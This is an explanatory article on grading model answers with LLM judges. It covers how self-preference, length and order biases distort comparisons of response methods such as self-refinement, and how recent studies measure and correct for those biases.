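# Grading a model's answers with the same model or with human raters: how each biases comparisons of response methods

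## What does it mean to compare two ways of answering?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Its reply depends partly on how someone asks. An instruction to reason step by step, a persona ("you are a careful doctor") or a request to check a draft can change the answer without any retraining. Each of these ways of getting answers is a response method when a study tests its effect. The baseline is the model's ordinary answers without the method.

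Suppose a researcher has 100 questions. A model answers each one twice, first without special instructions and then after being told to criticise its own draft and rewrite it. A grader reads both answers to each question and picks the better one. The model that writes the answers is called the generator. A grader that is also a model is called the judge, and using the same model for both jobs is called self-evaluation.

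*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment. It compares a model's one-pass answer with the answer the same model produces by writing a draft, listing its faults and revising it, for up to four rounds. When GPT-4 judged its own dialogue replies, the preference score was 74.6 for the revised replies and 25.4 for the one-pass replies. On school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer, the same procedure raised GPT-4's accuracy from 92.9% to 93.1%.

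That contrast does not prove the judge was biased. Madaan and colleagues attribute the flat mathematics result to the models' failure to notice their own mistakes, since ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. They also compared 150 pairs of dialogue replies themselves, blind to which was which, and chose the revised reply in 47.6% of pairs and the plain one in 19.7%, with no preference in the rest. So human graders also favored the revised replies, although these graders had invented the method. These numbers don't show how much of GPT-4's 49-point margin came from better replies and how much came from the grading.

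### Why let a model do the grading?

Researchers use models to grade answers mostly because human raters are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice and were the first to study it systematically, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, though a few groups were already trying it. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to 80 two-part questions, and had GPT-4 grade the answers too. GPT-4 agreed with a human grader about as often as two humans agreed with each other. The rates were 85% and 81% with ties excluded, and 66% and 63% with ties included.

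Later studies have found much the same. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of verdicts about whether a reply broke a given rule, while humans agreed with each other on 88.9%. Model judges can also be much faster. Croxford and colleagues used them to grade summaries of patient records in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*. According to the review *Artificial Authority*, the study's best-known judge took 22 seconds per summary, while physicians took about ten minutes, and its scores tracked the physicians' closely (an agreement coefficient of 0.818, where 1 is perfect).

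Researchers have quickly taken up using models as judges. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Before 2023, fewer than 1% used a model judge. In 2025, 46% used one and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% of that year's papers checked the model judge against people.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people depended on how far apart the two models being compared were. It was about 70% when they were closely matched and nearly 100% when one was much better. Two response methods applied to a single model will often be closely matched, so the average agreement may not carry over to them. The study also gave the first warning that models may favour their own answers when judging. Compared with human graders, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher and Claude-v1 gave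 its own a win rate 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour its own. Some judges also favoured other models. Zheng and colleagues could not tell whether the bias was real, partly because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

### Three forms of grading

The running example uses pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers and chooses the better one or declares a tie. This method can detect differences too small to show in separate scores, but the order of the answers can affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave judges two deliberately similar answers and then swapped their order, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24%. They addressed this by running every comparison in both orders and counting a win only when the same answer won twice.

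A judge can instead score each answer on its own, for example from 1 to 10, and the researcher compares the averages. With many methods to test, this takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of methods. However, the scores are less stable than pairwise judgments and may shift with a different judge.

The third form is the rubric, a written list of criteria that the judge marks as met or not met. *RefineBench* (2025) applies it to self-revision. The model is invited to keep improving its previous response until it finds nothing left to refine, and a judge then answers "Yes" or "No" to each question on a checklist. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that a rubric avoids both the order problem of pairwise comparison and the calibration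 problem of numeric scores.

### What the measured difference contains

Whatever the form, each side's measured grade is the grade it deserves plus the judge's error. Subtract one side from the other and the result is:

**measured difference = true difference + (grading error on the method's answers − grading error on the baseline's answers)**

An error is positive when the judge is too generous and negative when it is too harsh, and each error term is an average over all the answers from one method. The "true" grade is the reference label the researcher accepts as correct, which may come from a program, people or a panel of models. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, derives this identity for yes-or-no grades and notes that it isn't new. Epidemiologists have known since the 1950s that a diagnostic test with different error rates in two groups distorts the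 comparison between them.

Anything that makes the two errors unequal is a confound, meaning a difference between the two sides, other than the quality being tested, that can produce the measured difference. Length is one example. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time. If self-criticism makes answers longer, a judge like Claude-v1 or GPT-3.5 will mistake the extra text for an improvement.

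Leniency, a judge's general tendency to grade generously whoever wrote the answer, doesn't affect the difference between two methods if it raises both scores equally. If revised and plain answers both deserve an average of 6 out of 10, a judge that adds one point to everything gives both sets a 7, and the difference is still zero. A judge that adds 1.5 points to the revised answers and 0.5 to the plain ones is just as generous overall, but it gives them 7.5 and 6.5, so revision wrongly appears to improve the answers by one point.

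When a judge grades with a rubric, the same error rate for two methods can produce different numbers of errors. Suppose the revised answers meet 80 of 100 criteria and the plain ones meet 60, and the judge wrongly marks a quarter of the unmet criteria as met for both. It reports 85 and 70. The lead shrinks from 20 to 15 because the plain answers had more unmet criteria for the judge to overlook. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the extreme case of a judge that marks every response correct. Both methods then score 100% whatever their true accuracy, so the scores hide any real difference between them.

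### How two equal methods come out at 58 to 42

Suppose the self-criticism method is truly better on 50 of the 100 questions and the baseline on the other 50, so neither is better overall. The judge wrongly gives the method 10 of the baseline's 50 wins (20%) and the baseline 2 of the method's 50 wins (4%).

| | Judge picks the method | Judge picks the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Method truly better (50) | 48 | 2 |
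| Baseline truly better (50) | 10 | 40 |
| Reported result | 58 | 42 |

The method's apparent 16-question lead is entirely grading error. In the formula, the true difference is 0, the method's total is 8 too high, and the baseline's is 8 too low, so the reported difference is 0 + 8 − (−8) = 16. General leniency could not have caused this, because a judge that must choose one of two answers can't credit both.

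If the judge instead errs at 20% on both sides, it moves 10 wins each way and reports 50 to 50, which is correct. But this second judge is worse by the usual measure, because it picks the right answer on 80 questions and the first judge picks it on 88. In most papers, 88% would pass for human-level agreement.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general rule for win rates. The reported win rate is the true win rate times the share of real wins the judge recognises, plus the true loss rate times the share of losses it mistakes for wins. If the true win rate is 50%, and the judge recognises 96% of wins and mistakes 20% of losses for wins, the reported win rate is 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.58. When the judge mistakes wins for losses as often as losses for wins, and does so less than half the time, the reported lead is smaller than the true one but the winner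 is the same. With both error rates at 20%, a true result of 70 to 30 is reported as 62 to 38.

Unequal error rates can also hide a real improvement. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) works through a case in which a change raises the share of good outputs from 63% to 65%. The judge passes 90% of the good outputs from the old version but only 87% of those from the new one, and it passes 5% of the bad outputs from each. The share of outputs it passes therefore falls by 0.25 percentage points, even though the true share of good outputs rose by 2 points.

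Asking more questions does not remove a judge's bias. Suppose a biased judge prefers one of two equally good methods on 58 of 100 questions. A cautious researcher might dismiss that result, because 100 tosses of a fair coin give 58 or more heads about 7% of the time. With 1,000 questions and the same judge, the expected result is 580 to 420, which chance would produce less than once in a million tries, even though the methods are equal. High agreement with people does not prevent this error either. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found in simulations that, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of declaring a difference that isn't there peaks when agreement is "almost perfect". This is likely because a small systematic bias looks statistically significant when the judge's scores have little random noise.

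### Does this happen with real judges?

A scorer's error rate may differ between prompts even when no model grades its own answers. Crayton asked six models about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, and varied the wording of the follow-up prompt. An automatic scorer that combined rules with a model judge counted the unsupported claims. In an audit of 288 answers, the scorer agreed with the reference labels on 92%, but it wrongly flagged 7 of 21 acceptable answers under one prompt and 1 of 38 under another. Those counts are small, and a test across all six prompts could not rule out equal error rates.

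The firmer evidence comes from 300 matched cases. Based on the scorer's labels, unsupported claims were 9.3 points more common after a follow-up expressing confidence in the model's knowledge than after a neutral request to reconsider. Based on the reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points, with a margin of error that included zero. The reference labels came from another language model, so they aren't definitive, although a second model's labels also gave a difference of 2.3 points.

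Average accuracy can easily hide the direction of a judge's mistakes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten current models mark 600 answers to very hard questions with the correct answer in view. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, but the share of their mistakes that favoured the answer being marked differed by as much as 56 percentage points between judges.

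A researcher can try to measure the judge's bias and subtract it. Arawjo recommends having people grade a small sample, using it to estimate the bias, and correcting the full result. But the sample has to be large and cover both sides of the comparison. When Crayton corrected another of the prompt comparisons using 48 labelled answers per prompt, the interval around the estimate ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, too wide to be useful. Human raters also have biases of their own, such as a liking for agreement.

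### When one model writes both sides

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good answers by others. Under self-evaluation, the judge in the running example wrote both the plain and the revised answers, so if it overrates all of its own work by the same amount, the surplus cancels, just as leniency does. Studies of the bias usually compare a model's answers with other models' answers, as Pombal and colleagues did when they found that it shifted scores by up to 10 points on a medical benchmark. For a comparison of response methods, the question is whether the judge overrates the revised answers *more* than the plain ones.

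Tan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?*, studied nine models revising literary translations in seven language pairs. Revision made the translations much more fluent but improved their accuracy only slightly and unreliably. From the pattern of edits and the probabilities the models assigned to the text, Tan and colleagues concluded that revision pulls a translation towards the reviser's preferred way of writing and does little targeted repair of errors. Revision therefore applies the model's preferences to an answer a second time, and a judge with the same preferences may score the revised answer higher for that reason.

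The last step is an inference, because Tan and colleagues graded with a model outside the nine and with human readers. The readers overwhelmingly preferred the revised translations for fluency, so at least part of what a same-model judge would reward is an improvement people also notice.

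## How much do models overrate their own answers?

How often a model prefers its own answers to another model's can't by itself measure self-preference bias, because its answers may really be better. Suppose a strong model and a weak model answer the same 100 questions, and the strong model then picks the better answer to each. It picks its own 90 times. If 90 of its answers really are better, that count shows no bias, but if only 70 are, the model has picked its own answer 20 times too many.

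Early studies often treated such counts as evidence of bias anyway. A better measurement needs a separate estimate of which answers deserved to win. Since 2025 several groups have built one, each on different assumptions. Nearly all of these groups compare answers from different models, so their results show how strongly a judge favours its own answers in general, not whether it favours them more under one response method than another.

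### Answers a program can check

The simplest estimate comes from questions with known answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The tasks were mathematics problems, short programming exercises and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge. Each model judged every pair in both orders. To separate good judgment from bias, the researchers looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

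These pairs give two measurements. The deserved share is the percentage of the judge's votes for itself that went to a correct answer. The rate of undeserved votes is how often the judge voted for itself when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right. Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had a deserved share of 96.6% on the mathematics problems. Its rate of undeserved votes was 86% on those problems and 73% on MMLU.

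Those figures are compatible. A model that is right on 95 of 100 such questions and always votes for itself, without reading the answers, would have a deserved share of 95%. Its rate of undeserved votes would be 100%, because it would also vote for itself on all five questions it got wrong. The deserved share mostly reflects how good the model is at answering. Chen, Wei and colleagues are therefore right about the outcome when they conclude that strong models prefer themselves mostly for good reason, but a high deserved share is weak evidence that the judge weighed the answers fairly.

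They also found that models that answered more accurately tended to be more accurate judges, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.90 across the three tasks. All of these findings depend on defining quality as correctness alone, which suits mathematics better than advice or prose.

### Other models as the reference

For open-ended tasks, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, took their reference labels from a panel of three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) that wrote none of the answers. The panel voted on which of two answers was better, and the researchers compared its verdicts with the judge's:

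**overrating = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the panel gives them**

This method assumes that a judge picks its own answer with probability σ(quality gap + bias), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the panel picks that answer with probability σ(quality gap), so subtracting the panel's probability from the judge's leaves the effect of the bias. The same bias changes the probability less when one answer is far better. With no quality gap, a bias of 1 raises the judge's probability from 50% to 73%, but with a gap of 3, it raises it only from 95% to 98%.

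Using the panel as the reference reversed one result. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its answers to general requests against those of Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model of similar size, it gave itself 52.3% of the wins. Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, and the panel gave it 54.5%. Qwen therefore slightly underrated its own answers relative to the panel, although the comparison with Llama alone suggested that it slightly overrated them.

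This method assumes that the panel's own biases are small or cancel out. As a check, human annotators compared 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The annotators gave the larger model 63% of the wins and the panel gave it 66%, but they agreed with the panel on the winner in only 74 pairs. The panel is therefore more reliable for averages than for single answers.

A less obvious assumption is that the judge can tell which answer is better. A judge that chooses at random awards itself half the wins. If its answers deserve to win only 8% of the comparisons, it appears to overrate itself by 42 percentage points, even though it has no preference for its own answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues reported an overrating of 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. The small model was competing with Llama-3.1-70B,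 so it would have lost most of the comparisons under fair judging.

### Taking leniency into account

If a model scores its own answers higher than people do, it may be biased towards itself or just lenient to everybody. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated the two with a regression, a statistical method that splits each score into several contributions. Leaving out a term for the quality being rated, such as completeness or factual correctness, their equation is:

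**judge's score = leniency + (alignment × human score) + self-bias, if the answer is the judge's own + family bias, if a related model wrote it + random error**

"Alignment" is how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. Say alignment is 0.8, self-bias is 0.25 and leniency is zero. If people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives the other model's answer 0.40 and its own 0.65. The regression estimates each term from thousands of such scores.

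Three trained human raters scored each of 5,364 answers from nine models, and the same nine models scored them too. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers too highly, two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. The last result came largely from one criterion, faithfulness to the source text, on which the human raters saw little difference between the models. The biases were small in absolute terms, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and a bias of about 0.02 was as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

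Noise in the human scores can inflate the estimates of self-bias. If a model's answers really are better, but the human scores capture less of the difference than the judge's scores do, the regression counts the extra difference as self-bias. The three raters gave the same score in 81% of cases because most scores were high, but their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They found broadly the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with scores from unrelated models in place of the human ones.

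They also had to assume that people and judges share the same general preferences. If a judge favors long answers more than people do but writes short ones, it may score its own answers lower for their length, which can hide its self-bias. Adding answer length to the regression barely changed the estimates, so this particular error is unlikely in their data.

### Pairs of equal quality

Another approach is to compare only answers that are about equally good, so that a fair judge would have no reason to prefer its own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers from 20 models to 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

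Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, in both orders. A vote counted only if the model picked the same answer both times. The researchers subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model picked a designated answer in both orders when other models had written both answers.

Eight models overrated their own answers, nine underrated them and three were close to neutral. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, 30.7 points above its baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, 22.9 points below its baseline of 42.2%.

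Some of those results mean little, because seven of the 20 models were poor judges. Even when one answer scored at least 2.5 points higher than the other, they picked it less than 80% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B was right in only 51% of these easy cases, so its self-preference of almost exactly zero reflects near-random choices. Underrating was also common among the 13 competent judges, four of which underrated themselves by more than 8 points. Six overrated themselves by more than 8 points, and three fell in between.

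When GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same answer, their scores differed by 0.54 points on average. That is twice the margin within which two answers count as equal, so many "equal" pairs probably contain a better answer and a worse one. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers, chosen to include many close calls, into groups by quality. Their groupings matched the automatic classification in 79.8% of pairs.

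Subtracting the baseline also fails to remove a judge's general preferences, such as favoring long answers, although Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that it does. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so those preferences average out before the subtraction. A judge that favors long answers and also writes them will therefore still appear to prefer its own. The baseline does correct for how often the judge changes its verdict when the order of the answers changes.

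### Would the judge have made the same mistake for someone else?

When answers can be checked, we can tell that a judge has wrongly voted for itself, but not why. The questions a model gets wrong are mostly ones it finds hard, and a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution. It would then vote more or less at random, or for whichever answer looked better, and some of those votes would go to its own answer.

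Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They begin by splitting a judge's votes for itself into deserved votes, where the reference label also favours its answer, and undeserved votes, where the label favours the rival. The judge's overall bias is the win rate it gives itself minus the win rate it deserves, and it has two parts:

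**bias = (share of questions it lost × rate of undeserved votes) − (share it won × rate at which it failed to recognise the win)**

Suppose a judge's answers are better on 60 of 100 questions and worse on 40. It votes for itself on 50 of the 60 and 24 of the 40, for a total of 74 wins. Its win rate is 14 points too high, because it gained 24 wins it didn't deserve and missed 10 it did. Measures based on overall win rates capture only this net difference. They don't show that the judge chose its own answer on 60% of the questions where that answer was worse (24 of 40), which is where self-preference would do harm.

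The control replaces the judge's wrong answer with somebody else's. For each question the judge lost, the researchers find another model that also lost to the same rival, and ask the judge to choose between that model's answer and the rival's. The judge has no answer of its own in this second comparison. The question is just as hard, and the rival's answer is still the better one. The difference between the two probabilities is the self-preference that poor judging can't explain:

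**Δs = s(own answer, rival's answer) − s(other model's answer, rival's answer)**

Here *s* is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers, and the researchers average Δs over all the questions the judge lost. In the example, if the judge also picks the other model's losing answer on 22 of the 40 questions, then 55 percentage points of the 60% undeserved rate come from ordinary misjudgment and 5 come from the judge's preference for its own answers.

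Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier lines of research, including both of the Chen studies. Reference labels came from programs where answers were checkable and from other models where they weren't. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the measured bias exceeded the control, and about half of the experiments lost their statistical significance. An average of a tenth leaves room for large exceptions, though:

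| Judge and task | Questions lost | Undeserved votes for itself | Excess over control (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 145 | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 50 | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 58 | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, general requests | 1,476 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, general requests | 324 | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 59 | 49.2% | −17.8 |

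On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time and for other models' wrong answers almost exactly as often, so it showed essentially no self-preference. On the same test, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 43% of the time. Misjudgment accounts for most of its votes for its own wrong answers, but the remaining 19.3 points show a clear self-preference.

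Chen, Wang and colleagues found that the smallest Qwen model overrated its own answers by 41.7 points, but this looks like the result of guessing, the coin-tossing discussed earlier. When the model was again compared with Llama-3.1-70B and its own answer was the worse one, it voted for itself 49.8% of the time, no more than in the control.

It is hard to guarantee that a control answer matches the model's own in quality, because two answers can lose to the same rival even when one is much worse than the other, particularly on open-ended tasks. This may explain the odd result that GPT-4 preferred other models' losing summaries to its own by 17.8 points. Its control summaries came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3, and if they were better than GPT-4's, a fair judge would also have preferred them. For the checkable tasks, Roytburg and colleagues matched answers more strictly, using only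 control answers that made the same error or only models of similar accuracy. The estimates became noisier but were broadly in the same direction.

### Is most of the bias just poor judging?

The evidence for this is good on checkable tasks. On the mathematics problems, the control removed almost 99% of the undeserved self-preference on average. It removed less on open-ended tasks: 83% for translation, 79% for general requests and 68% for questions that invite false answers. Studies of personas and self-revision often use open-ended tasks, where more of the bias remains. The reference labels for the three open-ended tasks also came from models, which makes the amount of remaining bias less certain.

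However, Pombal and colleagues ran their own check for difficulty in their study of rubrics, and it did not support the idea that hard questions explain the bias. Recognition may also play a part, since Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that self-preference rises with a model's ability to recognise its own text. But the summarisation experiments in that study are the ones in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed no positive excess over the control.

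If poor judging were the main cause, step-by-step reasoning should reduce the bias. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges cast fewer undeserved votes for their own answers when they reasoned this way before giving a verdict. With the control in place, however, the benefit is inconsistent. For Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, reasoning cut the excess from 23.3 points to 9.7. For Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics, the excess rose from −2.8 to 18.4, although the −2.8 figure is based on only 28 questions. Yang, Hu and colleagues tried step-by-step reasoning on four strongly biased judges and found that it sometimes made the bias slightly worse. Reasoning may improve a judge's overall accuracy without removing its bias towards its own answers.

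Undeserved votes distort a ranking of different models whatever their cause, because a weak model that judges its own contests by guesswork will rank too high. In a comparison of two response methods, guesswork mostly shrinks the measured difference, as equal error rates do. A real preference for the model's own writing style is more worrying there, because self-revision may strengthen that style in the responses.

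### Are stronger models more biased?

The two Chen studies seem to disagree about whether stronger models overrate themselves more. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to vote for their own wrong answers, while Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger models overrated themselves less. Much of the conflict comes from what they count. A strong model has few answers that should lose, so even a high rate of undeserved votes adds little to its overall win rate. For example, a model that should lose 5% of its comparisons but votes for itself in 80% of those gains 4 percentage points, while one that should lose 80% and votes for itself in half of those gains 40.

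Once the control removes the guesswork, the larger models in these tests do lean more towards themselves. On MMLU, the excess for the Qwen2.5 models rises steadily with size:

| Qwen2.5 model (billions of parameters) | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess over control (points) | 2.8 | 10.3 | 12.9 | 17.1 | 19.3 |

The Llama models follow the same pattern, from −12.6 points for the smallest to 23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. The trend also holds for the general requests that Chen, Wang and colleagues used, where the excess is about zero for the smallest Qwen models and 11.9 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. So the same data can make small models look the most or least biased, depending on whether the measure counts guesswork.

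The pattern is less clear between model families. Yang, Hu and colleagues found no clear link in 20 models between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference. DeepSeek-V3 wrote some of the best answers and was almost neutral, DeepSeek-V3.2 overrated its own answers by 22.6 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 underrated its own by about as much. Training probably matters as well as size, and a researcher can't assume that the best available model is the fairest judge of its own work.

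### Do these results hold for the models of 2026?

Most of the judges in the control experiments date from 2024 or earlier. The checkable tests are hard to repeat with current models because the method requires wrong answers. Even Qwen2.5-72B gave only 20 losing answers on the mathematics problems, and stronger models would give fewer. Studies of newer judges have therefore used other designs, and their results conflict.

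*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and all ten then scored the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them. GPT-5.5 scored its own selections 0.86 points higher than the other models' selections, and Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher. But nearly every judge scored Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

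That is strong evidence against a general tendency for models to favour their own choices. It is weaker evidence about answers that models write themselves, because here every model picked from the same ready-made sentences. The design deliberately removed differences in wording and style, which a judge may need in order to favour its own work.

Current models still overrate their own written answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all the answers to each question, with authorship hidden. The researchers compared the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven. Both ranks are for the same text, so a model doesn't score higher on this measure just because its answers are good.

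All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. This bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked it first overall, so its bias was only 0.97 places. The two Qwen models overrated their own answers even though they rarely ranked them first. In simulated consultations with patients, the average bias was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

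Random misjudgment can't explain the largest of these effects. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 out of eight, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. A judge ranking at random would have placed them at 4.5 on average, close to where the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol was applying some consistent standard that favoured its own answers and that the other judges didn't share.

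It is less certain whether that standard is wrong. Ansari and colleagues treat the other judges' average rank as the fair one, but their physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so no human ratings yet show whether the model or the other judges are closer to good medicine. The study also lacks a control like the one Roytburg and colleagues used, so it can't distinguish a model's preference for its own answers from a preference for any answer with certain features.

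A measurable bias does not always change the conclusion. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of risks to children from language models, used a regression to control for how strict each judge was and how often each model gave unacceptable answers. Judges were still somewhat more lenient toward answers from their own model family, but correcting for this left the models' ranking much the same.

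## Why would a judge favour its own model's answers?

Many judges overrate their own answers even when they aren't told who wrote each one. Researchers have proposed four explanations: the judge recognises its own writing, it prefers text that it finds predictable, it repeats the mistake that produced the answer, or it shares training with the model that wrote it. All four can be true at once. Some of the resulting biases disappear when the judge's own model wrote both answers.

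### Recognising its own writing

A judge that can recognise its own answers may rate them too highly. This ability to tell its own text from text by people or other models is called self-recognition. It doesn't require self-awareness, because typical words or sentence lengths can identify an author.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested whether models prefer their own summaries of news articles because they recognise them. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those by people and two other models 73.5% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 examples, both models became more than 90% accurate, and the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, followed the same trend.

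This is a correlation, and Panickssery and colleagues say they have not fully established a cause. The two tests are also very similar, since in both the model sees two summaries and answers "1" or "2". A model trained on hundreds of examples in which the right answer was the number of its own summary may keep giving that number when asked which summary is better. The unrelated tasks don't rule this out, because their right answers had nothing to do with authorship.

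Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, changed the text instead of the model. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages, explained their choices, and then judged their own answers against other models'. When the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, replacing two words of the judge's explanation with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise it as its own and more likely to choose the correct answer. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so they had not simply made the explanation worse. This is better evidence that recognition causes the preference, but synonyms also make the text less predictable to the judge, so the experiment can't fully separate recognition from familiarity.

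Telling a judge that it wrote something changes the score. In a second experiment with story elements, Chae and colleagues labelled each selection either "your own selection" or "another language model", and half of the labels were false. Scores averaged about 4.9 out of 7 under the first label and 4.5 under the second, regardless of which model had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. For research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by only about 0.2 points out of 10 and slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

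These labels show how a judge responds when told who wrote an answer, but not that it can identify the author unaided. The medical study by Ansari and colleagues also counts against recognition as the main cause. If recognition were the main cause, revealing which model wrote each answer should have strengthened the bias, but doing so reduced the bias by about 8%. One possible reason for the conflict is that a model's name affects a judge less than the words "your own" do.

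### Preferring familiar text

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and choosing among the likely ones. Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a whole text. If the text has *n* tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

**perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)**

Suppose someone asks how to look after a cold, and the answer is "Drink plenty of water". If each word is one token and their probabilities are 0.25, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.625, the product is 0.0625, or 1/16. The perplexity is the fourth root of 16, which is 2, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely words. If "plenty" is replaced with "loads", at a probability of 0.03, and the other probabilities stay the same, the product falls to 0.00375 and the perplexity rises to about 4, although the advice is the same.

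A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, because it wrote them by choosing words to which it assigned high probability. A judge that scores low-perplexity text higher will therefore favour its own answers, even if it doesn't recognise them as its own.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether judges favour answers they find more predictable. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the judge finds a text, and compared the judges' choices with the human votes. Four of six open models favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. Their preference changed little when one of the answers was the judge's own, which suggests they were responding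 to familiarity rather than authorship.

That analysis leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain GPT-4's probabilities, so they could not test whether perplexity explained the gap. They did find the same preference for predictable text in several Llama models.

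Pombal and colleagues checked whether self-preference disappears among the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable. Their self-preference ratio, where 1 means none, was 1.03 for these answers on a health benchmark but 1.48 on a coding benchmark, so predictability can't fully explain self-preference on code. Judges also favoured their own answers more when they recognised them.

Chae and colleagues found no general self-preference in their unlabelled test. They also count this result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each model had a distinctive pattern of story choices. But they assumed that a judge would find its own pattern familiar, which is weaker evidence of familiarity than a perplexity measurement.

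### Making the same mistake twice

If a model has learned the wrong figure for a drug's safe dose, it may give that figure in an answer and later mark the answer correct. This isn't favouritism, because the model would accept the same wrong dose from any source. Shared errors may therefore explain some of the votes that Roytburg and colleagues, using their control, attributed to poor judging.

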